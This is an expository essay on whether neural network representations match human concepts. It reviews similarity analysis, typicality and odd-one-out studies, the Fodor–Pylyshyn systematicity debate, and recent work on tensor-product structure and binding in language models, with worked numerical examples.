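Networks that detect detail can still group things in ways that few people would. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier whose vectors for lizards lay close to those for some plants and fruits, because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds. Classifiers of this kind rarely confuse one class with another, so the difference between a lizard and a plant was probably present in the vectors, but it was small compared with other differences.

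A representation can therefore draw very fine distinctions without drawing the same ones people do. Networks recover many of people's broad categories, but their representations often don't match people's judgements of which members are typical and which categories are similar. At least in vision, much of the mismatch seems to be in how much weight each distinction gets, since a simple linear adjustment can bring the vectors much closer to human judgements.

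### Comparing distances instead of entries

The seventh entry of one network's vector has no particular connection with the seventh entry of another's, and people have no numbered entries to compare. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) faced this problem when comparing computer models with brain recordings. Their solution, *Representational Similarity Analysis*, usually called RSA, is to compare distances. Researchers show both systems the same items, measure how far apart each system's responses are for every pair of items, and check whether the two sets of distances agree.

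Here is an invented example with three items and two networks, one of which has an extra dimension.

| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin | (0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Robin | (3, 0) | (7, 2, 1) |
| Chair | (0, 6) | (1, 2, 4) |

In both networks, the penguin is 3 from the robin and 6 from the chair, and the robin is 6.7 from the chair, even though the coordinates look unrelated. Suppose people rate the same three differences as 2, 8 and 9 out of 10. The order is the same, so the rank correlation between people's ratings and either network's distances is 1. In a third network, the penguin's two distances might be swapped, perhaps because penguins and chairs both stand upright. The correlation with people's ratings would then be 0.5.

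*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear decoder reveals only one projection of the arrangement, whereas a full table of distances, suitably corrected for noise, captures what any linear projection could reveal.

But two systems can have similar distances for different reasons. If every animal in a set of pictures stands on grass and every vehicle is on a road, a network that detects only the background will produce much the same distances as a person who is thinking about animals and vehicles. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar distances could explain why comparisons between image networks and primate vision have produced contradictory findings.

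### Nebraska and Guadalajara

Philosophers argued about such comparisons before RSA had its name. Paul Churchland held that concepts are positions in a space and are similar if their positions are close. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses his example of a space for faces, with dimensions for properties such as nose width. Churchland thought a realistic version would need at least twenty dimensions.

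Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that different minds don't share the same dimensions. If one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara, the first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks. Churchland's account doesn't define similarity between positions in spaces with different dimensions.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied with an experiment. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, they trained networks on the same categorisation task but with different input codes and numbers of hidden units. They compared the distances between activations, much as RSA does, and found that the networks had arranged the inputs similarly. Churchland considered this a decisive answer.

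Fodor and Lepore objected that the dimensions in the experiment are neurons, whereas the dimensions in Churchland's theory are properties such as hardness or weight, and similar patterns of neural activity needn't have similar meanings. They also imagined two people who agree about how hard, black and heavy rocks are, although one thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on every shared dimension, but it would be odd to call the concepts similar.

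The rock example counts against Churchland's suggestion that one mind's space can sit inside another's. It is less of a problem for comparing distances. Someone who thinks rocks are animate should place them closer to animals, so a comparison that includes animals would show the difference. But a comparison limited to rocks, bricks and coal might not, so the result depends heavily on which items the researchers choose.

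The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that Laakso and Cottrell's work answers the objection about differently built networks. It also describes Calvo Garzón's later objection that two people know such different things about their grandmothers that their activations for "grandmother" would hardly match. Measuring the distance between those activations cannot show how much of that knowledge belongs to the concept.

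Fodor and Lepore's best point is that any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one. Two systems could agree almost perfectly about the similarity of a thousand landscapes and still disagree about whether one of them contains a tiger.

### Typical birds

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of human categories in language models. The researchers took 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and extracted vectors for the items from more than 40 models. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, from 0 (chance) to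 1 (perfect).

The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that each model looks up before any processing, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. These figures are a little uncertain, because the appendix lists scores of at most 0.29 for the looked-up vectors of individual language models, and the difference from 0.45 isn't explained.

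The models captured typicality much less well. People consider robins more typical birds than penguins, so if a model's vectors reflect typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues measured closeness with cosine similarity and compared it with people's ratings. For the looked-up vectors, BERT's rank correlation was 0.38 on the smallest dataset and lower on the others, and most models that generate text were below 0.15. The older static vectors from word2vec did better, at 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that separated categories best generally tracked typicality even less well.

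Cosine similarity is a crude test, though, because a probe might still find the distinction in a small part of the vector, as with the pictures that CLIP represents almost identically. The looked-up vectors are also only a text generator's starting point, so the weak results from later layers are more informative.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by

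$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{e \in c}\lVert e - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

where $e$ is an item's vector and $\bar e_c$ is the average vector in category $c$. The first term is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. The second measures how spread out each category is. Lower scores are supposed to be more efficient, and the clusters from the models' vectors scored lower than the human categories.

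But the vectors in the second term come from the model, and k-means minimizes that term. Suppose a model places robin, sparrow, penguin and chair at 0, 1, 5 and 6 along a line. K-means pairs the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the chair, which gives a score of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The human categories, three birds and a chair, give a worse score of 0.81 + 3.5 = 4.31 because the model put the penguin next to the chair. The score doesn't measure how much nuance people or the model retain. The clusters also come from the researchers, while the model itself keeps all four positions distinct.

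So the evidence that these vectors track typicality poorly is reasonable, but the evidence that models discard more detail than people do is weak.

### Tomatoes, milk and wine

Other researchers ask people and models to compare objects. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that the third object provides context for comparing the other two. People may pair milk with a tomato when the third object is a table, since both are food, but if wine replaces the table, they may pair the milk with the wine, since both are drinks.

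The main database for this test, THINGS, contains 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). That covers fewer than one in 200 of the possible sets of three, so researchers fit a model to fill in the rest. A common one gives each object a list of non-negative amounts, most of them close to zero, and predicts the probability that people will pair objects $i$ and $j$ rather than include $k$:

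$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose the amounts stand for "food" and "drink", with the tomato at (1, 0), milk and wine both at (1, 1), and the table at (0, 0). The chance of pairing the tomato with milk is 58% when the third object is the table and 21% when it is wine. Each object's amounts are the same in both cases, so a fixed set of named dimensions can account for at least this kind of context effect.

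Du and colleagues (2025) applied the method to choices made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the results. Each set of choices gave a space of 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, with labels such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The models' spaces agreed strongly with the human one and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to certain categories.

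*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for the dimensions behind the human judgements. Many are plain, such as "food-related", "red" and "tubular", but others are less so, including "wood-related or brown", "repetitive or spiky" and "oriented or many things". The first of these three makes sense because many wooden things are brown, but the last looks like a guess at something English has no good word for.

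These results show that people's and models' answers have a similar structure when researchers describe both in the same way. The dimensions are readable partly because the method requires sparse, non-negative amounts, which tends to produce dimensions that people can name. The models were also answering questions about familiar objects, and could draw on what people have written about those objects. The models' internal vectors might be arranged quite differently.

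### Smelling and kicking

Agreement between language models and people is weaker for properties that people know through their bodies. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of words with ratings from language models. The preprint of their study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), covers 4,442 words and properties including emotion, mental imagery, the senses and movement. The ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's closely on properties that don't depend on the senses or movement, but less closely on those that do.

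GPT-4 matched people's judgments more closely than GPT-3.5 did, and the preprint links the improvement to training on images. This is plausible, and the improvement extended to related properties such as touch. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that training on images was the cause.

A later study, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), suggests that newer models still have this problem. It repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept. People's lists for abstract concepts such as freedom tend to include bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. Across 21 models, the answers differed greatly and consistently from people's in how they connected abstract concepts with this kind of experience.

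The same study used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma models and found features related to the senses, internal states and social life. The models may therefore represent these properties but not mention them when people would, although finding a feature doesn't show that it is active for the right concepts.

### Moving the lizard

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested image networks on three kinds of odd-one-out question: those with pictures from broadly different categories, those with all three pictures from the same category, and those where the answer depended on a boundary between categories. Guessing would get a third of the questions right. The table shows how well the networks agreed with the majority of people, before and after training on human-like judgements, and how well people agreed with each other.

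| Type of question | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

(A network can beat the figure for people because the target is the majority's answer, which individuals don't always give.)

The networks were already good at category boundaries, which classifiers learn. They were worst at comparing broadly different things, where the weakest did barely better than chance. Ordinary training with labels rewards a network for separating lizards from leaves, but not for putting lizards closer to dogs than to leaves.

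To change this, Muttenthaler and colleagues first learned a linear transformation of an existing image network's vectors that best predicted people's choices in THINGS. The resulting "teacher" reached 61.7% accuracy, close to the limit of about 67% set by disagreement among people. They used it to generate many artificial judgements about other pictures, then trained several networks on these judgements.

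A toy example shows why a linear transformation can change similarities so much. Suppose the first entry of a vector measures texture and the second measures whether something is an animal. A lizard is at (5, 1), a leaf at (5, 0) and a dog at (1, 1). The lizard is at a distance of 1 from the leaf and 4 from the dog. Multiplying the second entry by 10 puts the lizard 10 from the leaf and leaves it 4 from the dog. The transformation changes which differences are large but adds no information, and the three things were already distinct before it.

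This is good evidence that the original vectors contained much of the information needed to make the human judgements. The further training also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On questions about broadly different categories, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from almost zero before training to about 0.5 afterwards.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

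Shani and colleagues found that language models do well on broad categories but poorly within them, while Muttenthaler and colleagues found that image networks do worst on broad comparisons. These results can be reconciled because "broad" means different things in the two tests. The language models were tested on category boundaries, such as sorting robins with birds and chairs with furniture, and the image networks also did well on those. The broad comparisons that image networks did worst on were between whole categories, such as whether birds as a group are more like fish than like furniture.

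The studies also differ in what they measure, since Du and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used models' answers, while Shani and colleagues used vectors. Researchers can get odd-one-out choices from vectors too. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) multiplies the vectors for each pair of pictures entry by entry, adds up the results, and treats the pair with the highest total as the most similar, leaving the other picture as the odd one out. A network might answer a question correctly using one direction that has little effect on these totals.

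Even studies of the same model's vectors can give different impressions. Shani and colleagues found typicality correlations no higher than about 0.16 for Llama 3 70B. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations from the same model and used them to predict human similarity judgements and ratings that change with context. It reports human-like structure, though accuracy on THINGS stayed below the limit set by human disagreement, and the fit was worse on visual properties. Neither result refutes the other, because typicality and similarity are different judgements and the two studies extracted their vectors differently.

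How closely a model matches people can also depend on the task used to test it. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), distances between concepts based on GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 82% of the variance in distances from people's lists of features, but 69% of the variance in distances from people's ratings of pairs. The paper concludes that people's concepts have much the same structure whichever task they do, whereas the model's structure depends on the task. GPT-3 is an old model, but anyone testing a newer one with a single task could run into the same problem.

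The statistics aren't interchangeable either, because a cluster score of 0.55, a rank correlation of 0.38 and an odd-one-out accuracy of 62% have different scales and ceilings. On THINGS, for example, 62% is nearly the highest accuracy the data allow.

None of these scores measures how fine a network's distinctions are. A network that separated every species of beetle would score lower if people thought all beetles looked alike, even though an entomologist would want those distinctions. A much cruder network could score well by matching people's main groupings. Training on human-like judgements still seemed to help in practice. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four networks on ten sets of pictures, with one labelled example per class, and accuracy improved after this training in 32 of the 40 cases.

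## Can vectors hold the structure that symbols make explicit?

Similarity scores mostly compare single things, such as a robin and a chair. But much of what people say depends on how things are arranged. "The editor sacked the owner" and "the owner sacked the editor" use the same words but describe different events. The newspaper ontology easily distinguishes such facts because its relation *employs* has one place for the organisation and another for the person, which the invented vectors for "paper" lacked.

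Vectors can record who did what to whom, and experiments from 2026 give good evidence that language models' vectors do, at least on tidy tasks. Unlike symbols, networks still don't guarantee that a relation that works for some things will work for all of them. In principle, the same vectors could hold both this structure and fine shades of meaning, but the best experiments so far tested only the structure.

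### An argument from 1988

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that neural networks could not explain a basic fact about thought. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts contain the same parts (John, Mary and loving) in different positions, as the two sentences do.
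3. Representations in a connectionist network don't have parts in this sense. A network consists of units that excite or inhibit each other, and it could have a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it represents things.

Fodor and Pylyshyn object to how vectors handle the arrangement and recurrence of symbols, not to fine detail. They point out that symbolic theorists had long analysed concepts into smaller features, and they treat the existence of such features as neutral between the two sides. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but they argue that this inference only works if "rabbits" is the same symbol both times. Smolensky's patterns for coffee would not be enough, because they only resembled each other from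 one context to the next.

The explanation in step 2 has a gap, because a symbolic program needn't be systematic either. Someone could write one whose only rule about love allows John to be the one who loves, but nobody else. Symbols therefore explain systematic thought only with an extra assumption about the rules that combine them. How systematic people are is also an empirical question. *Systematicity*, a study that combined psychological data with simulations, found strong evidence that people can generalise based purely on structure. Two common kinds of network fell short of this, but networks that used tensors to process relations did not.

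Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as a circuit board can run a word processor. *Systematicity redux* explains that this leaves connectionists with a dilemma. Their theory is inadequate if their networks can't explain systematic thought, and it isn't an alternative to a language of thought if the networks explain it by implementing one. Researchers proposed many networks in response, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

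### Who is chasing whom?

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. If "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3) and "chase" is (0, 2), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (3, 6). The sum depends on which words are present but not on which word fills which role. Representing that assignment of words to roles is called binding.

One solution is to have a separate feature for every combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. As with separate predicates for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can, there would soon be too many, and nothing would connect the feature for cats that chase with the feature for cats that are chased.

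In 1990 Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a method that needs only one vector for each word and one for each role. To bind a word (the filler) to a role, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

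$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}(1,\ 1)+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}(1,\ -1)=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

"Dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the right-hand column differs between the two sentences, because the left-hand column is the plain sum of "cats" and "dogs".

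We can read out the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by the subject role, entry by entry, then adding the products and halving the result. The top row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the bottom row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which together form the vector for "cats". Using the object role instead gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is the vector for "dogs". The answers are exact because neither role vector is a multiple of the other. With three roles, an exact reading requires role vectors with at least three entries, but an approximate reading can still be quite accurate with fewer.

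Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that such a representation doesn't contain its parts. Anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" has to write "cats", but the vector (2, 1) appears nowhere in the matrix for that sentence. They doubted that an absent part could cause anything. Researchers can test this in a trained network by subtracting the supposed part and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes.

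### Swapping a network's vectors for an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such representations without anyone building them in. Smolensky himself is one of the researchers. They approximate a network's vector $E$ for an input by

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

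where $f_i$ is the vector for filler $i$, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication used for the cats and dogs. The matrix $W$ and constant $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result, so that it can look like a meaningless list of numbers and still have the same structure underneath.

The researchers first decide what the fillers and roles might be. Next, they adjust the numbers in the equation until its vectors match the network's as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the equation's, run the later part of the network on them, and count how often it still produces exactly the right output.

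They began with small networks of four types, which they trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The equation did best when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. The output was right 97.3% of the time on average for the worst of the twelve combinations of network and task, and above 99% for the other eleven.

A scheme that gave every letter the same role, and so ignored order, did badly, which shows that the equation can't fit just anything. A scheme with 729 roles also did worse than the successful one with 21, so having more numbers to adjust doesn't explain the success. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. The scheme that ignores order then did reasonably well, which suggests that networks encode order mainly when the task requires it.

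### A sentence packed into a full stop

In large language models, McCoy and colleagues first looked at the vector for the full stop that ends a sentence, the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. They studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that one vector.

On simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders made no mistakes in any model or layer tested, whether they received the real vectors or the equation's approximations. On more complicated sentences, they usually got more than half exactly right from the real vectors. Oddly, they did better with the approximations. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, a decoder trained on real vectors reconstructed 71% of the sentences from real vectors and 96% from approximations.

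McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors follow the symbolic structure imperfectly and that the equation removes the imperfections. This seems likely, since the decoder must have learned to rely on something that the real vectors share with the ones the equation produces. However, the structure at the full stop was mostly word order. Roles based on position in the sentence worked better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis.

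Since the decoder was new, these results show that the structure is readable but not that the models use it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw logical conclusions from pairs of premises, predict the output of short Python programs, and make sentences passive, put them in the present tense, or turn them into questions.

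This time, vectors computed from the equation replaced the model's own at every layer, for all the parts of the prompt that varied. GPT-OSS then produced its answer as usual. Its average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. In the best approximation, the vector at each word describes that word and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object".

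### Moving an adjective

If the equation is right, it should also predict how to edit a vector. To turn "the economists stopped the polite tourists" into "the polite economists stopped the tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" describing the object and added its vector for "polite" describing the subject. They made this edit to every vector that should contain the information, then checked whether GPT-OSS's answers fit the new sentence.

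| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to another noun | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. The researchers had fitted the equation to reproduce vectors, not to make edits succeed, so the result is more convincing than a successful swap along a direction that a search selected because swaps along it worked. It is also a good answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, because subtracting a part that isn't visible in the vector changes what the network does.

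Which positions need editing depends on the change. Editing the vector at a word was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word to a different role also required edits at later positions, so information about structure seems to be spread across more positions.

The edits might only change word order. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth, but the nouns have different grammatical roles. If only order mattered, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other. With prepositional phrases, these mismatched edits worked at most 7% of the time, compared with at least 94% for matched ones. With relative clauses, mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time, so the model's representation of grammar isn't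 completely separate from word order.

### Words in unfamiliar places

The equation has enough adjustable numbers to learn a separate vector for each pair of word and role, so it could fit well even if the network had only a long list of unrelated features such as cats-as-subject. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted it again without certain pairs. For instance, they might fit it on sentences with "doctor" as an object but never as a subject, then use it to predict the vector for a sentence in which the doctor does something. The network had been trained on sentences with "doctor" in both roles, so this tested whether its vectors for the two roles are related in a regular way.

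They compared the results with a demanding baseline, a random guess by someone who knows the words in an example but not their roles. If the example contains three unfamiliar pairs, the words can be arranged in six ways, so the guess has a one in six chance of being right. For $n$ unfamiliar pairs, the chance is $1/n!$. They also tested the method on an artificial network that had an unrelated vector for each pair. The equation fitted this network well but failed completely on unfamiliar pairs, as it should.

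The equation generally did much better than the baseline on real networks. It did so for eleven of the twelve kinds of small network, for the full stops in all seven language models (apart from some of their first layers), and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS. However, the researchers had to penalise the equation for using more dimensions than it needed. On examples with five unfamiliar pairs, accuracy in three models was zero without this penalty and 86% to 90% with it. They used these examples to choose the size of the penalty.

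Arithmetic was the exception in GPT-OSS. On the examples used to choose the penalty, accuracy with two unfamiliar pairs was 43%, below the baseline of 50%. This may be because the model's vectors already contain partial results, such as the product of 3 and −4. A product depends on both numbers at once, so the equation can't predict it by adding a contribution from each.

### What the equation leaves out

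McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly, and they say so. They also supplied the roles themselves. For the Python problems, they used 3,771 of them, such as "second element of the list y, which is the first list defined". That is reasonable for testing how a network stores structure that researchers already understand, but the method doesn't discover unknown structure in ordinary text. (An earlier version could learn the roles by itself in small networks.)

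A good fit doesn't identify the roles uniquely either. If a network records positions only from the left, roles that count from both ends will still fit, because the extra information can go unused. Several other proposals for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of the same equation, and this method doesn't show which of them a network uses or how the network produces these vectors.

The equation adds up separate contributions, and this is its most important limit for the comparison with symbols. Once the researchers have assigned the roles, "paper" as the subject contributes the same vector whether the paper burns, sacks its editor or wins a prize, so the equation misses any shift in the word's meaning that depends on the verb. Smolensky's coffee example from 1988 was about this kind of shift, so the equation he helped to test in 2026 leaves out what he had once thought distinctive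 of networks.

An approximation that keeps every word and role but drops every shade of meaning could get full marks on the tests. For example, GPT-OSS can make "The paper sacked its editor" passive without determining which sense of "paper" is meant.

### Where the structure runs out

Networks with regular vectors can still fail to behave systematically. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. When "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in the training data, a network often made mistakes with it as an object. This is probably because training makes vectors regular for the combinations in the training data, with no guarantee for the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably say they had predicted this. In the newspaper ontology, by contrast, a new Person can immediately edit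 a document or work for an organisation, whatever anyone has said about that person before.

Lovering and Pavlick looked for a similar weakness in image networks in an earlier paper, *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022). They turned some of Fodor's requirements for concepts into tests. They generated pictures of 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

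The networks did well on three of the four tests. They named about 98% of the pictures correctly. Probes trained to detect a part such as "vertical" mostly still worked on classes they hadn't been trained on. Erasing one part's direction from the vectors mostly left the other parts readable.

The remaining test was whether the answer depended on the parts, and all five networks failed it. After the researchers erased the layout, a probe could no longer detect it, but the classifier that named the pictures still distinguished classes that differed only in layout. Perhaps "dax" had its own representation, separate from those of its parts. But the researchers erased only one direction at a time, so a copy of the layout may have survived elsewhere. Erasing more directions damaged the other parts too. The experiment also used simple combinations in which order doesn't matter, so it didn't test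 whether the networks could represent relations such as who chases whom.

A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues provides stronger evidence of missing structure. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always gave legal turns, and probes could usually read the current junction from their activations. But the models often allowed different continuations after two routes that led to the same junction and had the same destination. A map reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that don't exist, some crossing others at impossible angles. Performance fell sharply when the researchers forced the models to take detours.

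A list of junctions and the streets between them would handle a detour easily. The models' trouble with detours comes partly from their training data, though, since models trained on random wandering formed more accurate maps than models trained on sensible routes. The random routes presumably included many more of the turns that a driver needs only after making a mistake.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues made a related point in 2025 by comparing two kinds of tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved on a website where people picked the most interesting images, and others were trained in the usual way to draw the same images. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distorted the whole picture. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, because it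 splits what should be one thing into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same problem. This is weak evidence about language models, though, because drawing a single skull doesn't require a network to learn that mouths open.

### Finding the right editor

Language models also have to bind things across longer texts, and researchers have found several ways they do it. Suppose a text states that Ann edits the *Herald*, Bob edits the *Echo* and Cal edits the *Star*, and ends with the question of who edits the *Echo*. A model could work out that the *Echo* is in the second pair and fetch the second person. Researchers had thought models relied on position in this way.

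Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models supplement it with two other mechanisms. A lexical one finds "Bob" through its paired word, "Echo", and a reflexive one uses a pointer to "Bob" itself. They found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. A database would need only one of these methods, which would work equally well for every row.

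Bindings also change. If Bob moves to the *Star*, the model has to stop associating him with the *Echo*. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used interventions to trace this updating to a small group of attention heads, the units that perform attention. These heads pass the new binding along and use it when a question requires it. Attention matches a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier ones. In Gemma models, both kinds of vector clearly reflect the binding, whereas in Llama models mainly the keys do. So two families of models can perform the same symbolic task with noticeably different vectors.

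### Shades within roles

McCoy and colleagues favour a view that Smolensky calls limitivism, according to which networks approach symbolic systems without quite becoming them. The average score of 90.3% for edits fits this view, since an exact symbolic system would score 100%. They also suggest that departures from exact structure may be useful, for instance by helping a network combine grammar with looser statistical knowledge.

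There is no mathematical reason why structure should drive out detail. Suppose the cats in the earlier example are kittens, and the context moves their vector from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1). The matrix for "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.2&1.2\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Reading out the subject gives (2.2, 1), which preserves the shade of meaning, and reading out the object still gives exactly (1, 3). The representation of the kittens is graded, but it is still clear who is chasing whom. If there are more roles than dimensions, changing one filler will also alter the readout of others, creating a trade-off between preserving shades of meaning and preserving structure.

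I therefore expect the two to coexist in real models, with more interference as sentences get more complicated. Most of the evidence for each still comes from separate experiments. Someone could test them together with two sentences, one about a paper that sacks its editor and one about a paper that blows off a desk. They would replace the model's vectors for each sentence with those computed from the equation, then ask the model whether the paper could catch fire.
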